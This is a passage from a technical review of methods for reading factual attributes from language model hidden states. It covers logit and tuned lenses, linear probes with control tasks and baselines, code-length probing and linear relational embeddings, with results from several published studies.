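This is a reasonable defence of the overall increase. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its output scores, so projecting the embeddings is less arbitrary than projecting, say, layer 8. The reply does much less to establish where the increase happens. Even if the projection is accurate near the first and last layers, related information could arrive at layer 5 and become visible only at layer 25, or it could arrive at layer 25. Telling these cases apart is the main problem for a study of which layers contain an attribute. Some related words may also rise in the last layers because they are plausible continuations, since those layers prepare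 the word after the name at this position.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that predictions from early layers agreed with the model's final output much more often when the final word was a determiner, a preposition or punctuation than when it was a noun, verb or adjective. If early projections generally favour such common words, they will fill many of the top 50 places and lower the attributes rate, whatever else the vector contains. Filtering them out before taking the top 50, as Sharma and colleagues did, reduces this effect.

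Belrose and colleagues measured how far off the projection can be in GPT-Neo-2.7B. Over a large sample of text, they averaged the probability that each layer's projection gave to each token, and compared this with the final layer's average. The difference was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits. So the projection systematically favours some tokens over others, whatever the text. On one example passage, it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

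They attribute the failures to two causes. Later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, so leaving their contributions out gives the prediction head a kind of vector it never normally receives. The format of the vectors also drifts from layer to layer, partly because a few coordinates with extremely large variance appear at some layers and not at others. Their remedy, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer:

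$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_{\ell}(x^{\ell}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_{\ell}\,x^{\ell} + b_{\ell})$$

The offset $b_{\ell}$ stands in for the average contribution of the missing layers, and the matrix $A_{\ell}$ converts the vector from the format of layer $\ell$ to that of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues call the pair a translator. Training starts with a translator that leaves the vector unchanged, then adjusts $A_{\ell}$ and $b_{\ell}$ on ordinary text to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction at the same position. The model's weights stay fixed.

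The tuned lens corrects much of the format problem. It had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better across the models tested. A translator trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a modest loss. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from it, so a study of a chat model may be able to reuse an existing lens.

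The tuned lens is less suited to measuring attributes because its translators are trained to match the model's next-token predictions. After "Joe Montana", the next token is likely to be a comma, "was" or "threw". A translator learns to extract whatever predicts those words, and training does little to make it extract "football" unless the model would also predict that word at that point. A tuned lens could therefore give a *lower* attributes rate than the logit lens at a layer where the vector holds plenty of information about the subject. It could also give too high a rate at an early layer, because a translator may learn to turn an early sign that a name belongs to an athlete into words that the model itself produces only in later layers. Belrose and colleagues argue that training on the model's own output, instead of correct answers, keeps the translator from learning facts that the model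 doesn't contain. Even so, a fact could appear at an earlier layer than the one where the model computes it.

The tuned lens also doesn't fix the candidate list's problems with relatedness and tokenization. Its best use here is to check the curve. If the logit lens and the tuned lens both show a rise at the same depth, a change of format is a less likely explanation. If only the logit lens shows one, the experimenter shouldn't interpret the depth of the rise.

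### The same rise at the end of the relation

The attributes rate can also grow across layers at tokens outside the subject. In *Relation Also Knows*, presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2025, Liu, Liu and colleagues applied the metric to the last token of the relation. In a prompt such as "Marco Reus is a citizen of", this is also the last token of the whole prompt. They used Wikidata to compile 200 possible answers for each relation and again took the top 50 tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the rate averaged across 1,000 facts rose from the first layer until about layer 36 of 48 and then levelled off. GPT-J showed a similar trend.

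Liu and colleagues conclude that the model gathers attributes relevant to the relation at this position and extracts the answer from them. As evidence, they compare the rate with the rank of the correct answer, averaged over prompts at each layer. The rank correlation between the two curves is 0.97 for GPT-2 XL and 0.73 for GPT-J.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two curves that rise steadily through 48 layers will have a rank correlation close to 1, whether or not one process depends on the other. Also, the next token at the end of the prompt is the answer, so one would expect a model completing "is a native speaker of" to favour the names of languages. The finding does show that enriching the subject is only part of what happens, and that a rising rate by itself can't identify where a model retrieves a fact.

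The rate can be high even when the top tokens don't include the correct answer. The extended version of *Relation Also Knows* (2024) lists the ten top tokens at layer 35 of GPT-2 XL for "Evan Dimas Darmono is a native speaker of". They include English, Arabic, Spanish, Sanskrit, Hindi and Italian, but not Indonesian, although Darmono is an Indonesian footballer. Scored against a list of languages, this vector would get at least 60%.

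The lists are also noisy. For religious affiliation, the Wikidata list includes Islam and Buddhism, but also "cathedral", hedonism and feminism. Lists can also omit correct answers, which the metric would then count as misses. Only 68% of the answers that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly, and 83% of GPT-J's, were on the list for their relation.

Geva and colleagues had found lower rates at the end of the prompt than at the subject's last token. This does not contradict the later study, because Geva and colleagues' lists contained words about the subject, while the later study's contained possible answers to the relation. A rate depends on both the vector and the word list, so two rates can be compared only if their lists are comparable.

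### Later uses, and a score for a single attribute

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the attributes rate could show how much a model knows about a field. They further trained versions of Llama-2-7B on texts from different fields, then tested each version's knowledge of artificial intelligence with a benchmark of sentence completions written by Anthropic's model Claude. They calculated the rate from only the final layer's output, because they considered projections from intermediate layers hard to compare across newer models such as Llama-2 and OLMo-2. The rate didn't correlate with the benchmark, while a measure based on how highly each model ranked the right technical term in a sentence had a correlation of up to 0.97. They found the same lack of correlation for the attributes rate with GPT-2 XL.

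The result is a good reason not to rank models by their attributes rate, but it is less relevant to the metric's original purpose of comparing layers within one model. The final layer at the end of a phrase like "machine learning" mainly predicts the next word, and "is" would be a fine prediction even if the model encodes a lot about the field. When Sharma and colleagues followed GPT-2 XL through its additional training, the rate did move in the expected direction, rising with training on artificial intelligence and ending lowest after training on materials science. Part of the difficulty with newer models may also come from the choice of matrix. Sharma and colleagues describe multiplying the intermediate-layer vector by the *input* embedding matrix. This works for GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for input and output, but Llama-2 has a separate output matrix.

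For a question about one attribute, comparing the right answer with the alternatives is better than counting related words. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) does this for models that process images as well as text. To test whether the vector for part of an image encodes yellow, it compares the word "yellow" with other colour words. Its score includes four variants of each colour word, with and without a capital letter and a preceding space, so that a model isn't penalised for ranking "Yellow" above "yellow".

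The same method can be applied to nationality. For each person, the experimenter projects the subject representation and ranks the names of the 20 countries in the study, using the highest-scoring variant of each name. The person's score is the share of the 19 wrong countries that rank below the right one, so chance is 50%. "Thailand" would now lower Sukarno's score if it ranked above "Indonesia". The projection gives some tokens high scores whatever the text, which might put the United States first for everyone, so the experimenter should first subtract each country's average score over all the people in the study.

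This version still needs country names that are single tokens, or at least have distinct first tokens. It also still applies a prediction head built for the last layer to the vector. A low score at layer 10 may mean that nationality is missing there, or that it lies in a direction the output matrix doesn't pick up.

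## Training and checking a probe for one attribute

Unlike the vocabulary projection, a probe learns from labelled examples which directions to read, so it isn't tied to the model's output matrix. This freedom is also the main risk, because a probe can learn, for example, which names sound Italian and then score well on a vector to which the model has added nothing. Training a probe is easy, and most of the work is ruling out such explanations for a high score.

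### The linear probe

For a subject representation $h$ and a fixed list of possible answers, a linear probe computes

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row per answer, and $b$ has one offset per answer. With 20 countries and GPT-J's vectors of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 81,920 weights and 20 offsets. Training adjusts them to raise the probability of the right country for the people in the training set, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Each layer has its own probe, whose accuracy is the share of people in the test set for whom the right country gets the highest probability.

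For a numeric attribute such as birth year, the probe is a linear regression, which has a single output and no softmax. It is usually scored by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the test data that its predictions explain. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than always guessing the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Accuracy on the training set says almost nothing. With 600 training people and 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can usually reproduce any labels at all, including random ones. For this reason, experimenters add a penalty on large weights, $\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$, to the quantity that training minimizes. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, worked out what goes wrong in a regression without it. They split the vectors into uncorrelated directions (principal components) and showed that the weight on a direction $v$ is

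$$w_v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\mathrm{cov}_{vf}$ is the covariance between the direction and the target $f$, $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance along the direction, and $n$ is the number of examples. A direction unrelated to the target still shows a small covariance by chance, typically around $\sigma_v\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$. Without the penalty, its weight is then around $\sigma_f/(\sigma_v\sqrt{n})$, which grows without limit as the variance shrinks. The probe therefore leans on directions that barely vary and carry only noise. The penalty stops this by keeping the denominator above $\lambda/n$.

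Emneby and colleagues saw the effect in Llama-2-7B when they predicted the birth years of 8,000 people from the last token of each name at layer 8. They scaled the birth years so that always guessing the mean gives a squared error of 1. The unpenalized probe had an error of 0.05 on its training people and 0.38 on the others. With a penalty, the two errors were 0.27 and 0.28. The penalized direction also influenced the model's answers far more; the later section on editing covers this kind of test. A nationality study with only 600 training people needs the penalty even more, with $\lambda$ chosen on the validation group.

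### Which sport an athlete plays

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, recalls athletes' sports. They began with several thousand athletes from Wikidata and kept about 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. The threshold was meant to limit lucky guesses. If the model guessed at random among the three sports for 1,000 athletes, it would be right about 333 times, and a filter that required only a correct answer would keep those athletes.

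The team used two kinds of linear probe on the last token of the name. One was ordinary logistic regression, as above. The other needed no training. The team had found an attention head in layer 16 that reads the athlete's vector, and they built a classifier by multiplying the head's weights by the output matrix's rows for the three sports. Replacing everything the model does from layer 16 onwards with this classifier lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98%. When the team applied it to earlier layers, its accuracy reached about 90% by layer 6 and levelled off around layer 8. Guessing would score about a third if the three sports are equally common.

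A classifier made from the model's own weights can't memorize athletes, and all the data can be used for testing. It also addresses one doubt about linear probes, because part of the model demonstrably reads the attribute linearly. But a head in layer 16 is fitted to the format of representations at that layer, so training a new probe at each layer is a safer way to find the earliest layer at which sport is readable.

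Google DeepMind did this for athletes whose names have two tokens, mainly in a version of the network reduced to the parts needed for the task. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with a clear jump between layers 4 and 5, and probes on the full model gave similar results. This counted against one of the team's hypotheses, that the earliest layers only scramble the name into a unique code and later layers look up the sport, because early probes should then have done no better than chance.

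In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) repeated the probing with 1,567 athletes in three newer models. Accuracy climbed over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and over layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. In these models and the original one, most of the rise comes within roughly the first quarter of the layers. The researchers couldn't do the same for CounterFact because its answers don't fall into a few categories. A classifier needs several examples of every answer, so this kind of probe works for nationality or occupation but not for the names of people's mothers.

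### Where a place is and when a person died

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark used linear regression with a penalty on six datasets. The two largest had 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures with their years of death. In Llama-2 and Pythia models, $R^2$ rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. In Llama-2-7B, $R^2$ 60% of the way through the layers was 0.88 for the coordinates of world places and 0.79 for years of death, but only 0.22 for places in New York City, many of which are obscure.

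Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that a probe could get such scores even if the model had no map. Suppose the vectors hold only the country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A linear probe for latitude could give each direction a weight equal to that country's latitude, and would then place every French town at the latitude of central France. The geographic information would come from the probe's training labels.

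Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes by leaving one whole country at a time out of the training data. They measured the error for a place as the share of other places whose predictions landed closer to its true location than its own prediction did, so random predictions score 0.5. In Llama-2-7B, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.170 when the place's country was missing from training. For historical figures, leaving out a century raised the average error only from 0.129 to 0.133. Gurnee and Tegmark called these results weak evidence that the models represent space and time themselves, since a hierarchy of group memberships could also produce them.

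*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reanalysed two of the datasets and found that group membership explains most of the scores. Predicting each place's position as the average for its true country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Predicting a person's year of death from the century alone gives 1.00 after rounding, because the dates span nearly 2,800 years. Within countries, the predictions from Llama-2-7B correlated with true latitude at only 0.35, and within centuries they correlated with year of death at 0.12. When whole continents were left out of training, the predictions were worse than always guessing the mean.

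These results weaken the claim that the models hold a detailed map or timeline. They are less of a problem for a study of nationality, where the attribute is itself membership of a group. But they show that even a linear probe can assemble a quantity that the model may never represent as such.

### Adding a hidden layer

A nonlinear probe puts a layer of intermediate units between the vector and the answer:

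$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,g(W_1h + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

The function $g$ sets negative values to zero. This lets the probe detect combinations that a weighted sum can't, such as a French first name with a Vietnamese surname. With 256 hidden units and 20 countries, the probe for GPT-J would have more than a million weights.

Gurnee and Tegmark compared the two kinds of probe at 60% depth in three Llama-2 models, with 256 hidden units in the nonlinear one. These are some of the $R^2$ values on test data:

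| Model | Target | Linear | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | World places | 0.881 | 0.897 |
| Llama-2-7B | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.775 |
| Llama-2-7B | Date of headline | 0.564 | 0.467 |
| Llama-2-70B | World places | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Llama-2-70B | Year of death | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Llama-2-70B | Date of headline | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Across all models and datasets, the hidden layer added at most 0.020, so a linear probe could recover almost everything that this nonlinear one could. This doesn't show that the model itself stores or reads the attribute linearly.

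On the headlines, the nonlinear probe scored lower than the linear one, even though it can represent nearly anything the linear one can. The lower score must therefore come from training, most likely from fitting noise. With 600 people, a small gap between the two probes may also mean only that the nonlinear probe had too little data.

It is harder to interpret the result when a probe with a hidden layer does much better than a linear one. The model may hold the attribute in a nonlinear form, or the probe may be inferring it from other information in the vector. If layer 2 holds only the pieces of a name and a nonlinear probe infers a nationality from how they combine, the probe has made the inference, not the model. Testing on people who weren't in the probe's training data limits this problem only for facts that names don't reveal. A probe can't infer from "Tim" and "Duncan" that Tim Duncan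 plays basketball unless it saw him in training or the model supplied the fact.

### What the name gives away

Names are a much better guide to nationality than to sport. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, a study from 2026, asked language models to choose among 99 nationalities given only a name. <br>

In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026), the best method scored 0.776. The score could overstate what names reveal if the models recognized some of the people, but a name is almost certainly strong evidence of nationality or region. Names are also evidence of other attributes, such as gender. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) found that the vectors for first names follow the share of women among real people with each name.

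In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), embeddings of Japanese, Ukrainian and Russian politicians formed small clusters by nationality, across political alignments. Sharing a first name also made politicians' embeddings more similar, apparently most of all when the model had little specific information about them. For such politicians, a nationality probe could succeed by using the name, without reading any stored fact.

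The remedy is to train the same kind of probe on the name before the model has processed it, using the input embeddings. Barenholtz did this for places and historical figures, with these results for $R^2$ on the test data:

| What the probe reads | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding of the name's last token | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Mean input embedding of the whole name | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
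| GloVe word vectors, averaged over the name | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The first two rows use Llama-2-7B's own embeddings. GloVe is an older set of word vectors that gives each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. More than half of the layer-24 score could therefore be obtained from the words in the name, even for year of death. The rest is a better estimate of what the layers add than the full score is. The larger size of the model's vectors doesn't explain this remainder, because cutting them to 300 dimensions, the size of GloVe's, lowered the scores by no more than 0.02.

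The mean embedding is still a fairly weak baseline, because it loses the order of the tokens and mixes the first name with the surname. A stricter baseline gives the probe separate embeddings for the first and last tokens, along with short letter sequences such as "-ović" or "-sson". This baseline probe should also get its own penalty, chosen the same way as the main probe's. Otherwise, the comparison may favour whichever probe had the better settings.

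Barenholtz also tested vectors that Wikipedia2Vec, another word-vector method, had learned for whole Wikipedia articles. Among people who had such a vector, these scored 0.80 for year of death, against 0.82 for Llama-2-7B. This is not a name-only baseline, because choosing the article already identifies the right person. The result suggests that much of what the model adds to a name is associations specific to that person. Adding them would count as enrichment, though it doesn't require anything like an internal timeline.

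When an attribute appears in a text instead of a name, the same check trains a classifier on the words of the text. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had Gemma-3-4b-it write 270 academic article introductions in the role of a British or a Chinese researcher or student. A linear probe on the vectors of the generated words, averaged over each text, identified the nationality 96.8% of the time at layer 18. A classifier given only the words and word pairs of the texts identified it 37.1% of the time.

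That second figure is far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because each of the 45 topics appeared equally often with both nationalities. When one British text goes into the test set, most of the remaining texts on its topic are Chinese, so a classifier that relies on topic words will tend to give the wrong answer. This effect should lower the main probe's score too, so it doesn't explain why that score is high. But the prompt stated the nationality, and the vectors could simply carry it forward. The experiment measures how a model keeps track of an instruction rather than how it stores a fact about a real person.

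### Random labels and control tasks

The simplest check on the procedure is to shuffle the labels and train again. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did this ten times for its probes of geography and averaged the results. For regressions, it reported how much of the error with shuffled labels the real probe removed:

$$\mathrm{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{error with real labels}}{\text{error with shuffled labels}}$$

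Jackson and colleagues got 49.9% with shuffled labels, almost exactly chance. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) probed whether a model had assembled a word from its pieces, keeping all examples of each word in the same part of the data. Its probe also fell to chance with shuffled labels.

Shuffling mainly catches leaks between training and test data. If the same person appears in both, a probe can memorize that person's randomly assigned country, and accuracy rises above chance (5%). If no one appears in both, accuracy stays near chance however powerful the probe is, so a chance result doesn't show that the probe ignores names.

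Control tasks are a more demanding version of the idea. Hewitt and Liang introduced them for parts of speech in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

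Their results, from an older language model called ELMo, showed that accuracy alone can reveal little about a probe. A linear probe got 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so it was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but much better at memorizing. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy, while dropout, a common way of limiting overfitting in neural networks, didn't reliably raise it.

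Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps with both tasks.

Control tasks need some adaptation when the subjects are people. When the task assigns random tags to words, a probe can score well by memorizing them, because most words in the test set also occur in training. If each person is assigned a random country and no one appears in both sets, the probe can't predict the test labels better than chance. Selectivity would then equal accuracy on the real attribute minus chance, and wouldn't measure memorization. The random labels have to depend on something that people in both sets share.

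A study from 2026 shows how to do this. <br>

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning would help a model reach the answer when inserted into another run. States from early in the chain helped more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing positions. One control therefore gave all states at the same position a single random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept the link between label and position but removed any other link between label and state. The probes trained on unshuffled labels beat this second control in all 50 cases.

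For nationality, the name is the equivalent of a position. To measure how well the probe memorizes name endings, an experimenter can give everyone whose name ends in the same token one random country. A better control groups people by the country that a name-only probe predicts for them, then shuffles the real nationalities within each group. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn that names like Rossi are usually Italian, but it can't learn which Rossi is Argentinian. Any accuracy the real labels add must come from information the name-only probe didn't pick up.

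Selectivity has critics. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from 2026, still presents it as a standard check, but an objection dates from 2022. <br>

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) got 74.48% on a control task with a probe that its other tests had shown to be the least able to learn by itself. The paper's explanation is that random labels don't guarantee that a representation lacks what the control task needs. A word's vector identifies the word, which is most of what a probe needs to look up a random tag. Control accuracy therefore reflects both the probe's capacity and how clearly the vector identifies its word or person. That clarity may change with depth, so two layers may differ in selectivity without differing in how well they hold the attribute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes from low selectivity only that one can't tell what the probe has exploited.

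### An untrained model for comparison

Another check is to train the probe on a network with the same architecture as the language model but random weights. The architecture alone mixes the tokens of a name, so even this network provides information the probe can use. If the probe does nearly as well on it, the score doesn't reflect what the language model learned in training.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) compared ELMo with a version that kept its trained word embeddings but randomized every layer above them. In one task, a probe classified named things into 18 types, such as person or location. Its accuracy was 92.3% from the embeddings alone, 93.5% from the first randomized layer and 95.0% from the first trained layer. Training the layer added only 1.5 points over randomizing it, so the 95.0% accuracy by itself is not strong evidence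 that the layer encodes a thing's type.

Randomizing the layers but keeping the trained embeddings isolates what the layers have learned, so it's the better choice for measuring enrichment. Randomizing the embeddings too removes whatever the model learned about individual tokens, such as that "Rossi" tends to appear near Italian words. The result then reflects more of the architecture and the spelling fragments that people's names share.

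### Counting the effort in bits

Accuracy doesn't measure how difficult it is for a probe to extract the attribute. Voita and Titov measure this by the fewest bits needed to send the labels using the probe. In this setup, a sender knows everyone's nationality and a receiver has only their vectors. Without a probe, sending one of 20 countries takes $\log_2 20 \approx 4.32$ bits per person. A probe that gives the right country a probability of one half reduces this to one bit.

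The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so its cost has to count as well. The easier of their two methods does this by sending the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first block without a probe, both sides train the same probe on it, and the sender uses that probe to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With $K$ possible answers, the total number of bits is

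$$L = |B_1|\log_2 K + \sum_{k=2}^{S}\ \sum_{j\in B_k}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{k-1}(c_j)}$$

where $B_k$ is the group of people in block $k$, $|B_1|$ is the size of the first block, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $q_{k-1}(c_j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on all the earlier blocks gives to person $j$'s true country $c_j$. A probe that finds the pattern from a few examples saves bits from early on. One that has to memorize each case saves very little until late.

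Code length distinguished real tags from random ones in cases where accuracy was misleading. On ELMo's embeddings, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on the random control tags, wrongly suggesting that the embeddings encoded the random tags better. The code was shorter for the real task, at 173,000 bits compared with 302,000 for the control. Across ten probe sizes, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight, but code length was never shorter for the control task.

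Code length was also steadier than accuracy when the probe's weights started from different random values. With one starting point, accuracy was higher for ELMo's first layer than for its second (97.48% against 97.31%), but with another it was higher for the second (97.48% against 97.38%). The code lengths for the two layers stayed well apart. Accuracy often differs this little between neighbouring layers, which is a strong reason to report both accuracy and code length when comparing them.

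With a set of 1,000 people, the order in which the probe sees them affects the results for the early blocks, so it helps to average over several orders. A short code doesn't rule out the name as the source, because name patterns can be quick to learn, so the code length should be compared with that of the name-only probe.

### Simple or powerful probes

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Some favour simple probes because they want to know which information is easy to extract from a representation. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a vector preserves all the information in its input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it, so the probe's success reveals little about the vector. Simple probes also resemble, at least partly, the way the model reads its own vectors. An attention head, such as the one that reads sport in Pythia, applies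 a linear map to what it copies from another position.

On the other hand, a linear probe will miss any useful information that is stored nonlinearly. Hernandez and colleagues may have found a case of this with companies, since GPT-J could name chief executives whom no linear method recovered. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues used information theory to argue in 2020 that probing should estimate the mutual information $I(y;h)$, which is how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the attribute. Any probe gives only a lower estimate of it, and better probes give closer estimates. By this reasoning, deliberately using a weaker probe makes the measurement worse.

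The argument is valid, but mutual information is the wrong quantity for comparing layers. When the model reads a bare name, the vector at every layer is a fixed function of that name. Processing can't create information about the attribute that wasn't already in the input, so

$$I(y;h^{\ell}) \le I(y;\text{name})$$

at every layer. A perfect probe would therefore report no enrichment at all, although the model clearly does something useful between layers 2 and 8. What changes is how easily a limited reader can get the attribute out, and measuring this requires a limit on the reader.

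That doesn't settle how tight the limit should be. Voita and Titov avoid fixing it in advance by using a code length that includes the probe's complexity. In their other coding method, training removes units that add more to the code length than they save. At ELMo's first layer, a probe that started with 1,000 units in each of its two hidden layers kept 55 and 35 for real parts of speech, but 272 and 260 for random tags. For a few hundred people, a reasonable compromise is to report a linear probe at every layer and add one with about ten hidden units as a check. If only the larger probe finds the attribute, researchers should report that and leave open whether the model or the probe combined the relevant information.

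### How 78% shrinks: an invented example

Suppose that in the study of 1,000 people from 20 countries, a linear probe at layer 15 identifies nationality with 78% accuracy. All these numbers are invented. Each person is in the test set once, and the probe's settings are chosen using a separate group.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Gap to 78% |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same country | 5% | 73 points |
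| Random countries for name endings | 14% | 64 points |
| Trained embeddings, randomized layers | 49% | 29 points |
| Mean input embedding of the name | 52% | 26 points |
| First and last tokens plus letter sequences | 58% | 20 points |

The 5% shows only that the probe isn't exploiting a common answer. In the second row, 14% is the accuracy on the control task, so the selectivity is 64 points. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the names reveal far more than the control could detect, and the best name-only probe is right for 58% of people. Each gap compares the layer-15 probe with a different baseline, so the gaps shouldn't be added together. The 20-point gap over the name-only probe, the strictest baseline, is the best estimate of what the model has made newly readable by layer 15. It amounts to 48% of the 42 points of error that the name-only probe leaves.

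The difference in accuracy needs a margin of error, and testing both probes on the same people helps narrow it. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people, only the layer-15 probe was right for 260 and only the name-only probe was right for 60. The difference is then 20 percentage points, give or take about 3. Repeating the procedure with ten different divisions of the people, as Google DeepMind did for athletes, shows whether the result depends on a lucky split. It can't make up for having only 1,000 people, because every division reuses them.

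An average over everyone can hide where the gain comes from:

| Group | People | Layer 15 | Name only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name points to the country | 700 | 90% | 76% | 14 points |
| Name doesn't point to it | 300 | 50% | 16% | 34 points |
| Country has its own language | 400 | 96% | 85% | 11 points |
| Country shares a language | 600 | 66% | 40% | 26 points |

The first two rows divide the same 1,000 people by name, and the last two divide them by language. Accuracy is much lower for people with uninformative names, but the gap is larger, so the probe is using something other than the name. It still misclassifies half of these people, although the model passed a test on their nationality.

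The language rows help show whether the probe is reading nationality or only native language. Suppose 12 of the countries form four groups of three that share a language. A probe that could read only native language would be right for all 400 people in the other eight countries and for a third of the remaining 600, which is 60% overall. The layer-15 probe is right for 66% of those 600 instead of a third, so the layer-15 vector must contain something that separates Austrians from Germans. That could still be country of birth instead of citizenship. The next step is to check the people whose country of birth and citizenship differ, though a sample of this size may include only a few dozen of them.

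## Reading the answer to a named relation from the subject representation

An ordinary probe fails for relations such as a person's mother, because almost every subject has a different answer. Three other methods can return any token in the vocabulary. One derives a linear map from the model's computation, another trains a linear map on known answers, and the third puts the subject representation into a new prompt and lets the model continue the text.

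### A linear map taken from the model

GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Let $s$ be the subject representation at "Davis" after some layer, and let $o$ be the last-layer vector at the final "the", which the prediction head turns into "trumpet". If the rest of the prompt stays fixed, $o$ depends only on $s$, so $o = F(s)$. The function $F$ includes every sublayer in between and is far from linear. Hernandez and colleagues asked whether a single matrix and offset could approximate $F$ for all the subjects of one relation. They call this approximation a linear relational embedding (LRE), a term from a 2001 paper by Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton.

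The derivation starts from one example subject with vector $s_i$. The Jacobian $J_i$ is the matrix of slopes of $F$ at that point. Each entry gives the rate at which one coordinate of $o$ changes with one coordinate of $s$. For vectors close to $s_i$,

$$F(s) \approx F(s_i) + J_i(s - s_i) = J_i s + \big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big)$$

which is already a matrix times $s$ plus an offset. One subject's slopes may be untypical, so Hernandez and colleagues averaged over eight:

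$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i \qquad\qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big)$$

For each of the eight, they put the other seven before it in the prompt as worked examples, such as "LeBron James plays the sport of basketball", so that the model would answer in the expected form. For most relations, the results levelled off after about five examples, and rewording the prompt made little difference.

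The average is a good estimate only if the ways in which $F$ departs from a straight line cancel out across subjects. In practice, $W$ underestimated how much $o$ changes from one subject to another. Hernandez and colleagues measured the true change along the path between two subjects' vectors, and found it about 2.5 times as large as $W$ predicted for athletes' sports and 4.2 times as large for countries' capitals. They link this to layer normalization, which discards the overall size of a vector. Their correction is a constant $\beta$ that makes the map steeper:

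$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

They set $\beta$ once per model, at 2.25 for GPT-J, choosing the value that gave the closest agreement between how well the maps read answers and how well inverted maps could edit them. The derivation does not determine $\beta$.

To score a map, one feeds its output to the prediction head $D$ and checks whether the top token matches the model's own. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which it does:

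$$\text{faithfulness} = \text{share of } s \text{ with } \arg\max_t D(\mathrm{LRE}(s))_t = \arg\max_t D(F(s))_t$$

The test used the model's answer, rather than the correct answer, as the standard, but the two are the same here because the test included only facts that the model gets right.

Faithfulness depends heavily on the scaling factor $\beta$. In GPT-J, average faithfulness over the relations was 43% with $\beta = 1$ and 59% with $\beta = 2.25$. The offset $b$ is the same for every subject, so when $\beta W s$ is too small, the output stays close to a typical answer. With $\beta = 0$, the map ignores the subject, yet it still matched the model 17% of the time.

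### Which relations the map can read

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, and faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of them. These are some of the results for GPT-J:

| Relation | Different answers in the data | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 24 | 92% |
| Country's capital | 24 | 88% |
| Athlete's sport | 5 | 76% |
| Person's native language | 30 | 65% |
| Person's university | 69 | 64% |
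| Person's occupation | 31 | 49% |
| Athlete's position | 14 | 42% |
| Landmark's country | 91 | 36% |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 21% |
| Person's mother | 962 | 14% |
| Company's chief executive | 287 | 6% |

The score for universities is probably too high, since many share the first token "University". Scores can also vary depending on which eight examples are used. For native language, the standard deviation over 24 random draws was 16 points. Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer for each relation by how well edits worked there, so faithfulness may be higher at other layers.

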